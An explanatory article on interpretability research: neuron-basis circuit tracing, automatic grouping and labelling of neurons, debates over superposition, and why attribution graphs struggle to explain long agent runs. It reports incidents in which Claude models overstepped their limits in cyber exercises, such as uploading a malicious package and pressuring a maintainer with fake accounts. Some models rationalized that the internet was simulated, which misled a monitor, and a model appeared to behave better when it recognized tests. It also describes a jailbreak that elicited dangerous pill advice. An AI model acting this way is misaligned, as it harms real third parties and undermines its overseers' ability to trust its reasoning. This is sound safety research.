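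The two teams also evaluated circuits differently. Anthropic's replacement and completeness scores count influence from error nodes as unexplained. The agreement test replaces neurons left out of the circuit with their averages, which preserves whatever they contribute to every sentence. The circuit therefore has to account only for what distinguishes singular from plural, which is much less than everything that determines the next word.

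Both results can therefore be right. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* points out that Anthropic never tried its gradient-based tracing with neurons in place of the CLT. But the paper compares neurons only with SAEs, so a direct comparison between neurons and CLTs is still missing.

### The capital of Texas, without a dictionary

The researchers also repeated the Dallas example on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, as one of 50 questions about state capitals. They kept neurons whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits. This left 257 neurons, and they picked 23 that had particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups like those in Haiku's graph, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital".

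Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the answer in the direction their labels suggest. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model answer with the capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state for most of the 50 questions. This is good evidence that some individual neurons have a consistent role. The six groups are weaker evidence, because people chose 9% of the traced neurons partly for their readable descriptions, and also chose the strength of each intervention.

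### Automatic groups and labels

In April 2026, the same team automated the grouping and labelling in *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). *ADAG* first gives each traced neuron two profiles. One records how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other how much the neuron contributed to each possible next token.

These profiles can include effects that the nearby text doesn't reveal. In a sample of neurons from Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens explained activations well only in the first three layers. Examples of text where a neuron is active may therefore give little idea of why it activates.

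ADAG then measures how similar two neurons' profiles are. If a is the similarity of their input profiles and b that of their output profiles, with negative values set to zero, the combined similarity is

2ab ÷ (a + b)

For a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, this gives 0.18, whereas a simple average would be 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in different directions therefore count as dissimilar. A clustering algorithm uses these similarities, averaged over prompts, to group neurons into supernodes.

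The method almost never put neurons with completely opposite effects in the same group. With 16 or 64 groups, at most 0.1% of the pairs within a group were opposites, compared with 10–23% for three standard clustering methods. But the groups were not sharply separated. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher values mean clearer boundaries, they scored 0.07 and 0.19.

To label a group, one language model proposes descriptions and another uses each description to predict the group's profiles. The description whose predictions correlate best with the real profiles wins. For eight groups in the Texas circuit, Arora and colleagues compared the winning labels with an expert's:

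| Profile described | Expert's label | Automatic label |
|---|---|---|
| Words that activate the group | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Tokens the group promotes or suppresses | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The comparison is biased toward the automatic labels, because each was chosen as the best of 20 attempts using the same test that produced the final score. It still suggests that a person no longer has to label every node by hand.

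On the full Dallas question, Llama originally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "capital city first token" made it answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Switching off "Dallas Texas" reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most of the 64 groups had little effect when switched off individually.

### Labels that point the wrong way

The harder test was a jailbreak that Transluce had found earlier. A user complains about the assistant's "ridiculous" advice, has five pills left and is in a hurry, and Llama sometimes recommends taking all five at once. Arora and colleagues traced about 150 rewordings of the prompt, sorted the neurons into 20 groups and then changed each group on the original prompt. Without intervention, 28% of 50 responses were harmful. These groups had the most notable effects:

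| Automatic label | Harmful when set to zero | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups are a convincing explanation. The safety group responds to "pills" and the second group to "ridiculous". Across the rewordings, jailbreaks succeeded less often when the safety group had more influence and more often when the second group had more. An investigator could hardly have guessed from the prompt alone that the insult mattered so much.

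The last two labels are misleading. Switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated the harmful answers, although the label suggests it should have made the answers more dangerous. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the harmful answers. A label can predict when a group is active and still give the wrong idea of what the group does, as happened with the features for "green" and desperation.

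### Which limits remain

A graph of neurons has no reconstruction error. If the model recovers a word from scrambled letters, some of its neurons and attention heads must compute that word, so a feature missing from a dictionary can't make the trace fail. Pruning still hides neurons, but researchers can restore them by lowering the threshold, which wouldn't reveal what an error node contains. Researchers also don't have to train a dictionary for each new model or rely on a replacement model whose steps might differ from the original's.

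Because of the frozen quantities, the edges are still only approximate guides to large interventions. High attribution doesn't guarantee control over the output either. *WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took the ten highest-scoring nodes from Circuit Tracer graphs of Gemma 2 2B and fixed them at raised activations while varying the prompt. The model kept its original output only 31% of the time in a task on film reviews and 50% in one on facts. A search for nodes sufficient to keep the output succeeded about 92% of the time and needed fewer than two nodes on average, although it set them to 6.5 times their highest recorded activation. These graphs were built on a replacement model, but using neurons instead doesn't in itself remove the problem.

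Attention also remains unexplained because the backward pass stops at the queries and keys. Arora and colleagues suggest adding QK attributions to the profiles but have not yet done so.

Inactive units are somewhat easier to find with a second prompt. In the earlier example, a "can't answer" unit had an activation of 0 for Michael Jordan and 3 for an unfamiliar name. The paired rule uses the difference, −3, so the unit can receive a large attribution even though it is inactive on the Jordan prompt. The same calculation would work with dictionary features.

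The most obvious drawback of tracing with neurons is the size of the graphs. The Texas trace has 257 neurons, compared with 55 nodes in the default graph for the acronym IASG. On the agreement task, keeping more than 80% of the behaviour took about 100,000 edges between neurons. Nobody can read such a graph without grouping the nodes, and then the result depends on the groups and their labels.

### Goodfire's case that networks are already clean

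The reliability of those labels depends on how many jobs a neuron has. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that most neurons in modern models have one main job. He had helped write the 2020 paper that introduced the standard examples of polysemantic neurons, and he now thinks that he and his co-authors misread those examples.

The main example was the car detector in InceptionV1 whose signal seemed to spread over dog neurons in the next layer. If the network had stored the car there in superposition, later neurons should recover the car signal from that combination, but according to Cammarata, none do. He attributes the network's messy late layers to its architecture. When he retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret,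 compared with almost none in the original. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as one for all cars, and did not combine unrelated things.

He attributes most of the remaining cases to "recursive generalization", in which the set of inputs a neuron detects grows by small, sensible steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself". Its final list of examples looks arbitrary to someone who hasn't seen the steps in between.

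Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two poles with one main job each. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Some of the improvement comes from better tools and newer models, but some may come from the definition, because the new figure depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and the audits as preliminary.

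### Tests on Qwen3.6

The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more precise measurements. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of the model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on every token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on the strong activations.

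Next, they traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these small circuits into modes. Circuits from two texts belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same job in both, even if the texts look unrelated. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways:

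- A judge model used them to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A simulator used them to predict strong activations token by token. Putting the predicted values in place of the removed neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- A model used them to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

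The first test is easier than it sounds, because random text seldom resembles what a specialized neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage. In ordinary text, only about 2% of the passages the judge flags would strongly activate the neuron (0.00095 ÷ 0.0509). The simulation is better evidence, since it measures whether a description captures the neuron activity that the rest of the model depends on.

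*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's Fellows programme, supports part of this case. It examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One Llama neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes "John". In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Recalling a fact usually involved many neurons, most of them related to that fact.

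Neurons can also be useful even when they are not the best tool. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The selected neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did.

### A smaller share but a larger number

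The most direct reply to Goodfire came in late November. Researchers posting as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token if their loss may rise by 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary models, without experts, the share fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number still rose about 20-fold:

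| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Describing everything the largest Gemma 3 computes on a 50-token prompt would take about 14 million neuron activations. Haiku's CLT has about 11,750 active features on a prompt of that length, though it misses part of the MLP outputs. These figures cover everything the model does to predict each token, so they are consistent with the 200 neurons for verb agreement. They show that understanding the whole computation takes much more than being able to read individual neurons.

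The reply also qualifies Goodfire's headline figure of 7.8%. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched because it is active on every token. When inneratom-ai counted that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the required share to 12%.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The researchers had not run this check on Qwen3.6, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. They had also not yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate.

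testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different problem: the results depend on which texts Goodfire used. The post asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and tokens that cause strange behaviour. An average loss can hide failures on such inputs. If a model's loss is 2 nats per token, a rise of 2.9% adds 0.058 nats. It could lose that much evenly, or it could lose 5.8 nats on one token in a hundred, where the correct token would become about 330 times less likely.

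### What is left of superposition

Cammarata's argument weakens the historical case for superposition, but other evidence remains. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used simple classifiers that took only a few neurons as input and found clear examples of both single-purpose neurons and superposition in language models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, explained the network less well than directions calculated from their joint activity. That result may not apply to newer designs, since Cammarata's experiments suggest that architecture makes a big difference.

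Counting the features a neuron responds to can't show whether a network uses superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes several ways in which neurons can respond to more than one feature without superposition. For example, two features can lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, although the network has as many dimensions as features.

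A possible reconciliation is that superposition occurs mainly in the residual stream. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream and that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. In Llama 3.1 8B, the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions to carry the output of about 459,000 neurons. The interference weights in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* fit this account, because neurons use the same stream and so even perfectly readable neurons could have large, meaningless virtual weights between them.

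### Changing the model or splitting its weights

Researchers can train a model to have readable units instead of looking for them in an ordinary model. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. One model learned to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In its circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

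The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same general performance. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, and the largest had only tens of millions of nonzero weights. Explaining a sparse model also doesn't explain the commercial models people use, though the team had preliminary results on linking the two kinds of model.

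Parameter decomposition works on a model that already exists. It splits each weight matrix W into simple parts:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part reads one direction, v, of its input and writes one direction, u, of its output. Training aims to produce a split in which the model needs only a few parts on any given input. The parts add up to the original weights, so no activation is left over for an error node to hold. The same method can also split the weights of attention heads. However, the method requires another training run, which also has to learn which parts matter on each input, and a poor split could still give a misleading explanation.

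The method began with toy networks and had reached small language models by 2026. Linsefors cites an early result in which Goodfire's version, VPD, found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there were neurons. If the MLPs had packed many more mechanisms than neurons into their weights, VPD should have found more parts, unless it missed some. Researchers would need to decompose a much larger model to learn whether this also holds for models like the ones Anthropic traced.

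## Long reasoning and autonomous agents, which tracing does not yet explain

In 2026, investigators had to explain why Claude models had broken into real computer systems and kept going for hours, a much longer behavior than producing a word or a sum. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such incidents. All happened during exercises that required a model to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve secret information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

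| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, where 15 outside systems installed it |
| An internal research model | Lost its target, decided the internet was a replica and broke into neighbouring systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried to abort an impossible task, failed, and broke into another party's systems |

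The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and the longest records contain about 2,000 actions.

A separate incident occurred during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

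During the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. The investigators wanted to know whether it had concluded this from the evidence or because doing so allowed it to continue. Tracing had answered a similar question about Haiku by showing that it had worked backwards from a user's hint to a false value for a cosine.

### What the investigators used

Anthropic read the models' written reasoning, inserted questions partway through the records, and edited them to see how the models would continue. It also used two tools for reading the models' internal activity. It does not list attribution graphs among its methods.

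Most of the evidence came from the models' behaviour. When shown each tool output on its own, separate copies of Mythos 5 judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly described the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

The investigators also added signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, at action 67. This raised the share of continuations that mentioned a possibly real target from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of them. One unambiguous line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, but in 22% of continuations the model then looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

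The main internal tool was the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into a paragraph of text. The other was the template lens, or T-lens, which measures how much an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. T-lens signals for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Of 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, 44 had an NLA explanation indicating that the environment was real.

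These results are weak evidence of hidden doubt. The T-lens difference is small, and NLAs can produce false descriptions. The 44 cases are also hard to interpret without knowing how often an NLA would produce the same text if the environment really were simulated.

The NLA results on follow-up answers have a similar problem. In 103 of 2,430 answers that denied any harm, the explanations repeatedly mentioned rationalization, for example "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so Anthropic notes that the explanation may only describe the text. It calls the internal results inconclusive on their own and trusts the written reasoning and the model's answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

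Anthropic had been more definite in its system card for Mythos 5, reporting that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that its reckless actions were transgressive. In the earlier Mythos Preview, Anthropic had found features related to concealment and strategic manipulation active during such actions, according to IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. An active feature suggests what a model represents, but it doesn't establish what caused the action.

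AISI's researchers relied on simulated replications and on questioning the model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

### A graph for a 10,000-token record

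An attribution graph explains one output token, and it grows with the number of tokens before it. The Haiku dictionary averages 235 active features per token, so a 10,000-token record has about 2.35 million candidate nodes, 200 times as many as a 50-token prompt. Those nodes form about 2.8 trillion possible pairs, about 40,000 times as many as for the shorter prompt.

A complete graph would take about 2.35 million backward passes, one per feature, each through a much longer text. Hanna and Ameisen's limit of 7,500 features would cover only 0.3% of them.

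Each generated token also needs its own graph. The graphs could share edges between earlier features, because later tokens don't affect those edges, but researchers would still have to calculate influence, prune the graph and interpret the result for every output token. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that each circuit takes a few hours of human work for prompts of a few dozen words. At two hours each, 10,000 graphs would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work.

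The incident records are longer still. The internal research model wrote about 50,000 tokens just while considering whether the internet was real. At Haiku's average number of candidate nodes per token, a graph for the last of these tokens would have nearly 12 million candidate nodes from this stretch alone.

### Why sampled text breaks the chain

Even with unlimited computing power, researchers couldn't join these graphs into one long chain of linear effects, because the model's choice of each token is not a linear step. Within a graph, a feature adds a definite amount to the score of each possible next token. The model then converts the scores to probabilities and picks one token at random according to them.

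Suppose a model is about to write either "simulated", with a logit of 2.2, or "real", with a logit of 2.0. The probabilities are 55% and 45%. A feature contributes 0.4 to the logit for "simulated", so without it the probabilities would be reversed. To choose a word, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "simulated" if the number is below that word's probability. If it draws 0.30, the model writes "simulated" with or without the feature. If it draws 0.50, the model writes "simulated" with the feature and "real" without it, and that difference may change everything that follows. The edge from the feature to "simulated" is 0.4 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the feature changed the word.

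The chosen word then becomes an input token. A graph for a later word can trace back through attention to features at the position of "simulated", but the token itself has no incoming edges, so the graph can't show why the model wrote it. Nor can the graph explain tool outputs, which come from other computers and depend on things outside the model.

Compaction also interrupts tracing in long agent runs. When the record gets too long, compaction replaces earlier text with a summary, so a later graph can lead back only to the summary. Mythos 5's record has two compactions, and after the second, the share of its answers that acknowledged possible real-world harm rose from near zero to about 40%.

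Researchers have estimated a word's effect by changing it and sampling many continuations. This estimate includes the effects of sampling and everything that follows from it, but doesn't show the steps inside the model.

Sampling also makes it less clear what needs explaining. The internal research model stopped its attack after it recognized a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed the record from that point for up to ten actions, the model backed down in only 5.5% of the replays. Even a perfect graph of the words with which it stopped would therefore explain a decision that the model rarely made in the replays.

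### A motive without a single token

To trace a motive, a researcher must first choose a token that expresses it. Mythos 5 settled on the malicious package between actions 60 and 69, spent hundreds of actions looking for an email address and a phone number, and published the package around action 1,400. A graph for a word in the upload command would probably show file names and programming syntax. A graph for one of the model's many uses of "simulated" might show little more than the model repeating its earlier conclusion, since tracing gives little insight when a model copies earlier text.

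The investigators found that the length of the run itself affected the model's behaviour. They inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then varied how many of the model's own turns came between the reminder and a harmful step:

| Turns after the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

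Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects it contributed to the biased reasoning. If so, the accumulated text of many steps is part of the explanation. A graph could include features from all of those steps, but each feature might have too little influence to survive pruning.

### Tracing a few tokens in each sentence

One way to reduce the cost is to trace only the tokens that seem to matter. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, used this to look for unfaithful chains of thought, meaning written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Their method, CIE-Scorer, works as follows:

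1. In each sentence, discard tokens that the model was nearly certain to write.
2. Replace each remaining token with an alternative, let the model finish the sentence again, and measure how much the meaning and the following predictions change.
3. Keep a few tokens that score highly on uncertainty and effect, and build a small attribution graph for the last of them, using only features on the selected tokens.
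4. Use a neural network to turn each small graph into a vector. This gives one vector per sentence for the internal computation.
5. Average the model's activations over each sentence to get a second vector, which represents the written reasoning.
6. Link the vectors of each kind into a graph of the whole argument, then measure the distance between the two graphs.

The neural network learns from labelled examples to make the distance small for faithful reasoning and large for unfaithful reasoning, so a large distance counts as a sign of unfaithfulness.

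Shen and colleagues tested the method on reasoning by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about logic, common misconceptions, mathematics and biology. The table compares its accuracy with that of CRV, an earlier method that traces every token position, and of a language model that judges the text:

| Dataset | CIE-Scorer | CRV | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA | 69.0% | Out of memory | 52.9% |
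| TruthfulQA | 78.0% | 68.0% | 61.1% |
| AQuA (mathematics) | 77.0% | 63.0% | 73.7% |
| HLE (biology) | 78.0% | Out of memory | 70.2% |

CIE-Scorer traced 62–69% fewer tokens than CRV and roughly halved peak memory use. Full tracing can fail on an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to exam questions, even on the GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory that both methods used. These answers are much shorter than an agent's record.

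The scores show that small graphs contain useful information about long reasoning, but they don't show that the method detects the model's real reasons. People assigned the labels using visible signs, such as an argument that seems to justify an answer chosen in advance, and nobody knows the internal process behind these examples. The eleven comparison methods also don't include a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, which might do as well without tracing.

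The detector was less reliable on unfamiliar subjects. When Shen and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, most transfers to or from mathematics kept less than half of the usual F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Each small graph uses only features on a few tokens of one sentence, so it leaves out direct contributions from the question and earlier sentences. The detector's output is a warning that something may be wrong, which a person would still have to investigate.

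### Longer contexts and automated analysis

Another approach is to use larger units than tokens. In June 2026, Anthropic researchers presented turn-averaged SAEs, which describe a whole turn of a conversation with one set of features. If a 10,000-token record had 100 turns, with 235 active features per turn rather than per token, its graph would have 23,500 candidate nodes instead of 2.35 million. But averaging would lose the order of events within a turn, and a single turn by an agent can contain both the evidence and the decision to ignore it.

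AI agents could do much of the work of reading the graphs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) names investigations that agents can run for researchers as one of the field's successes. Goodfire's agents already write descriptions of neurons, and *ADAG* groups and labels the nodes of a circuit automatically. Neither has shown that an agent can connect thousands of graphs into a correct account of a long run.

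In the incident investigation, Claude reviewed 9.2 million records that an initial scan had selected from about 481 million. But when Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors, a prompted Claude Opus 4.8, on the PyPI record, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5's written reasoning had led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. An automated investigator that reads graphs alongside the model's own explanations could be misled in the same way.

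### Two teams change direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now starts with a safety problem, chooses a task that measures progress on it, and tries simple methods first.

Nanda and colleagues write that they were disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse engineering, including their own. They spent much of 2024 improving the balance between error and sparsity in SAEs, but learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. They learned more from practical tests, such as finding that classifiers built on SAE features mostly did not work better on unfamiliar data, as they had expected them to. They still consider SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

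Their list of obstacles to full reverse engineering includes several from earlier cases, such as dictionary error that shows no sign of disappearing and components that compensate when researchers remove others. It also includes sampling, tool calls and multi-turn conversations.

Their main example of the new approach is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model recognized the tests. When researchers subtracted a direction representing this awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The most effective direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not produce a better one. This shows that researchers can usefully change a model's behaviour without understanding most of its mechanism. But Nanda and colleagues also say it is difficult to verify that such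 a change comes from reduced awareness and not from side effects, which is a question about mechanism.

They describe ambitious reverse engineering as one bet among several, which might still succeed with time and investment. They argue that researchers should judge it by its results on practical tasks.

Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had historically focused mainly on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, it had shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at other levels of abstraction. Its current subjects include misalignment that models don't put into words, the causes of unwanted behaviour,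 and how training generalizes.

Lindsey stresses that this work is urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. After incidents involving real systems, investigators also need to be able to explain what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

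### Reading activity without tracing it

The tools that suit this work read a model's internal state directly. The simplest is a probe, a classifier that gives an activation x a score such as w · x + b. Checking a 10,000-token record at one layer takes 10,000 of these calculations, so a probe can run while the model works. However, a probe needs labelled examples and is limited to the property it was trained to detect. It might also respond to something that merely accompanies that property.

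Activation oracles allow more open-ended questions. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, they are language models trained to answer questions about their own activations in natural language. Like NLAs, they give answers that people can read immediately. However, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay criticizing DeepMind's approach, argues that nobody can trace an NLA's explanation to the part of the activation that produced it, and that the explanation may describe thoughts the model never had.

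The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. It uses Jacobians, the tables of small changes and their effects from Olah's toy example. Researchers calculate one at each of many token positions and average them:

M = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N) / N

Each layer has one matrix M, which researchers calculate once and can then apply to any text. To get the readout, they multiply an activation by M and convert the result into scores for words.

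A few noisy positions can distort the average. If four positions have effects of 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 9, the average is 3, even though three are close to 1. An improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and learns a weight for each. In practice, the weights mostly discard groups that produce poor readouts. In tests by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, which Anthropic published in October 2026, the J++ lens was more reliable than the original at finding the intermediate concepts a model used in its reasoning.

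On the Dallas question, a good lens might show "Texas" in the middle layers, but not what activated it, what it contributed to the answer or whether a shortcut bypassed it. A circuit adds those connections. The lens's matrix also averages over many contexts, so it may be inaccurate for an unusual one, whereas an attribution graph uses the attention patterns and active features of the particular prompt.

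### The case for continuing with circuits

In the incident investigations, an NLA explanation that mentions rationalization is consistent with either a model that invents reasons to continue or one that sincerely argues for a mistaken belief. The two cases differ in what caused the belief. If the goal of completing the task contributed to the model's judgement that the internet was simulated, a sufficiently good circuit would contain a path from the goal to the judgement. Suppressing the task features should then weaken the judgement even if the evidence stays the same.

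Tracing has made such distinctions on short prompts. When a harmful purpose made Haiku choose wrong answers, Anthropic found the cause in the interactions between features in the attention heads. A readout of the "correct answer" feature could not have explained the errors. In work published in May 2026, well after the DeepMind announcement, Anthropic also used connections to identify the desperation feature that led to blackmail.

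Researchers could use resampling to find an important step and then trace only that step. Action 67 is a good candidate because added evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote about the target but barely changed what it did. Comparing graphs with and without the evidence might show why it affected the statement more than the action. This would still require a good dictionary for a much larger model than Haiku, and it would not explain the other 1,800 or so actions.

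A longer-term reason to understand the mechanism is that a correct account of it could, at least in principle, show when the same behaviour would occur again. A probe that works on past incidents may not work on a different kind. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* describes the field's purpose as predicting how models will behave in new situations and learning how to change their goals safely.

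Practical tasks may also be a poor guide to which basic research will eventually matter. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. This is a reason to keep some curiosity-driven work, but it doesn't help decide how much, or whether circuits deserve it more than other basic research. DeepMind's team also leaves room for such work, though it sets aside only about two weeks for open exploration before looking for a task to test the result.

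Circuits could become more useful if models stop reasoning in readable text. When a model writes out ten steps, sampling separates them into many graphs. If it performs those steps internally before writing one token, they all belong to the same graph, and they can't be read in the text instead. However, the early graphs of Haiku became less informative as the number of internal steps grew, so the dictionaries would have to lose much less information at each step.
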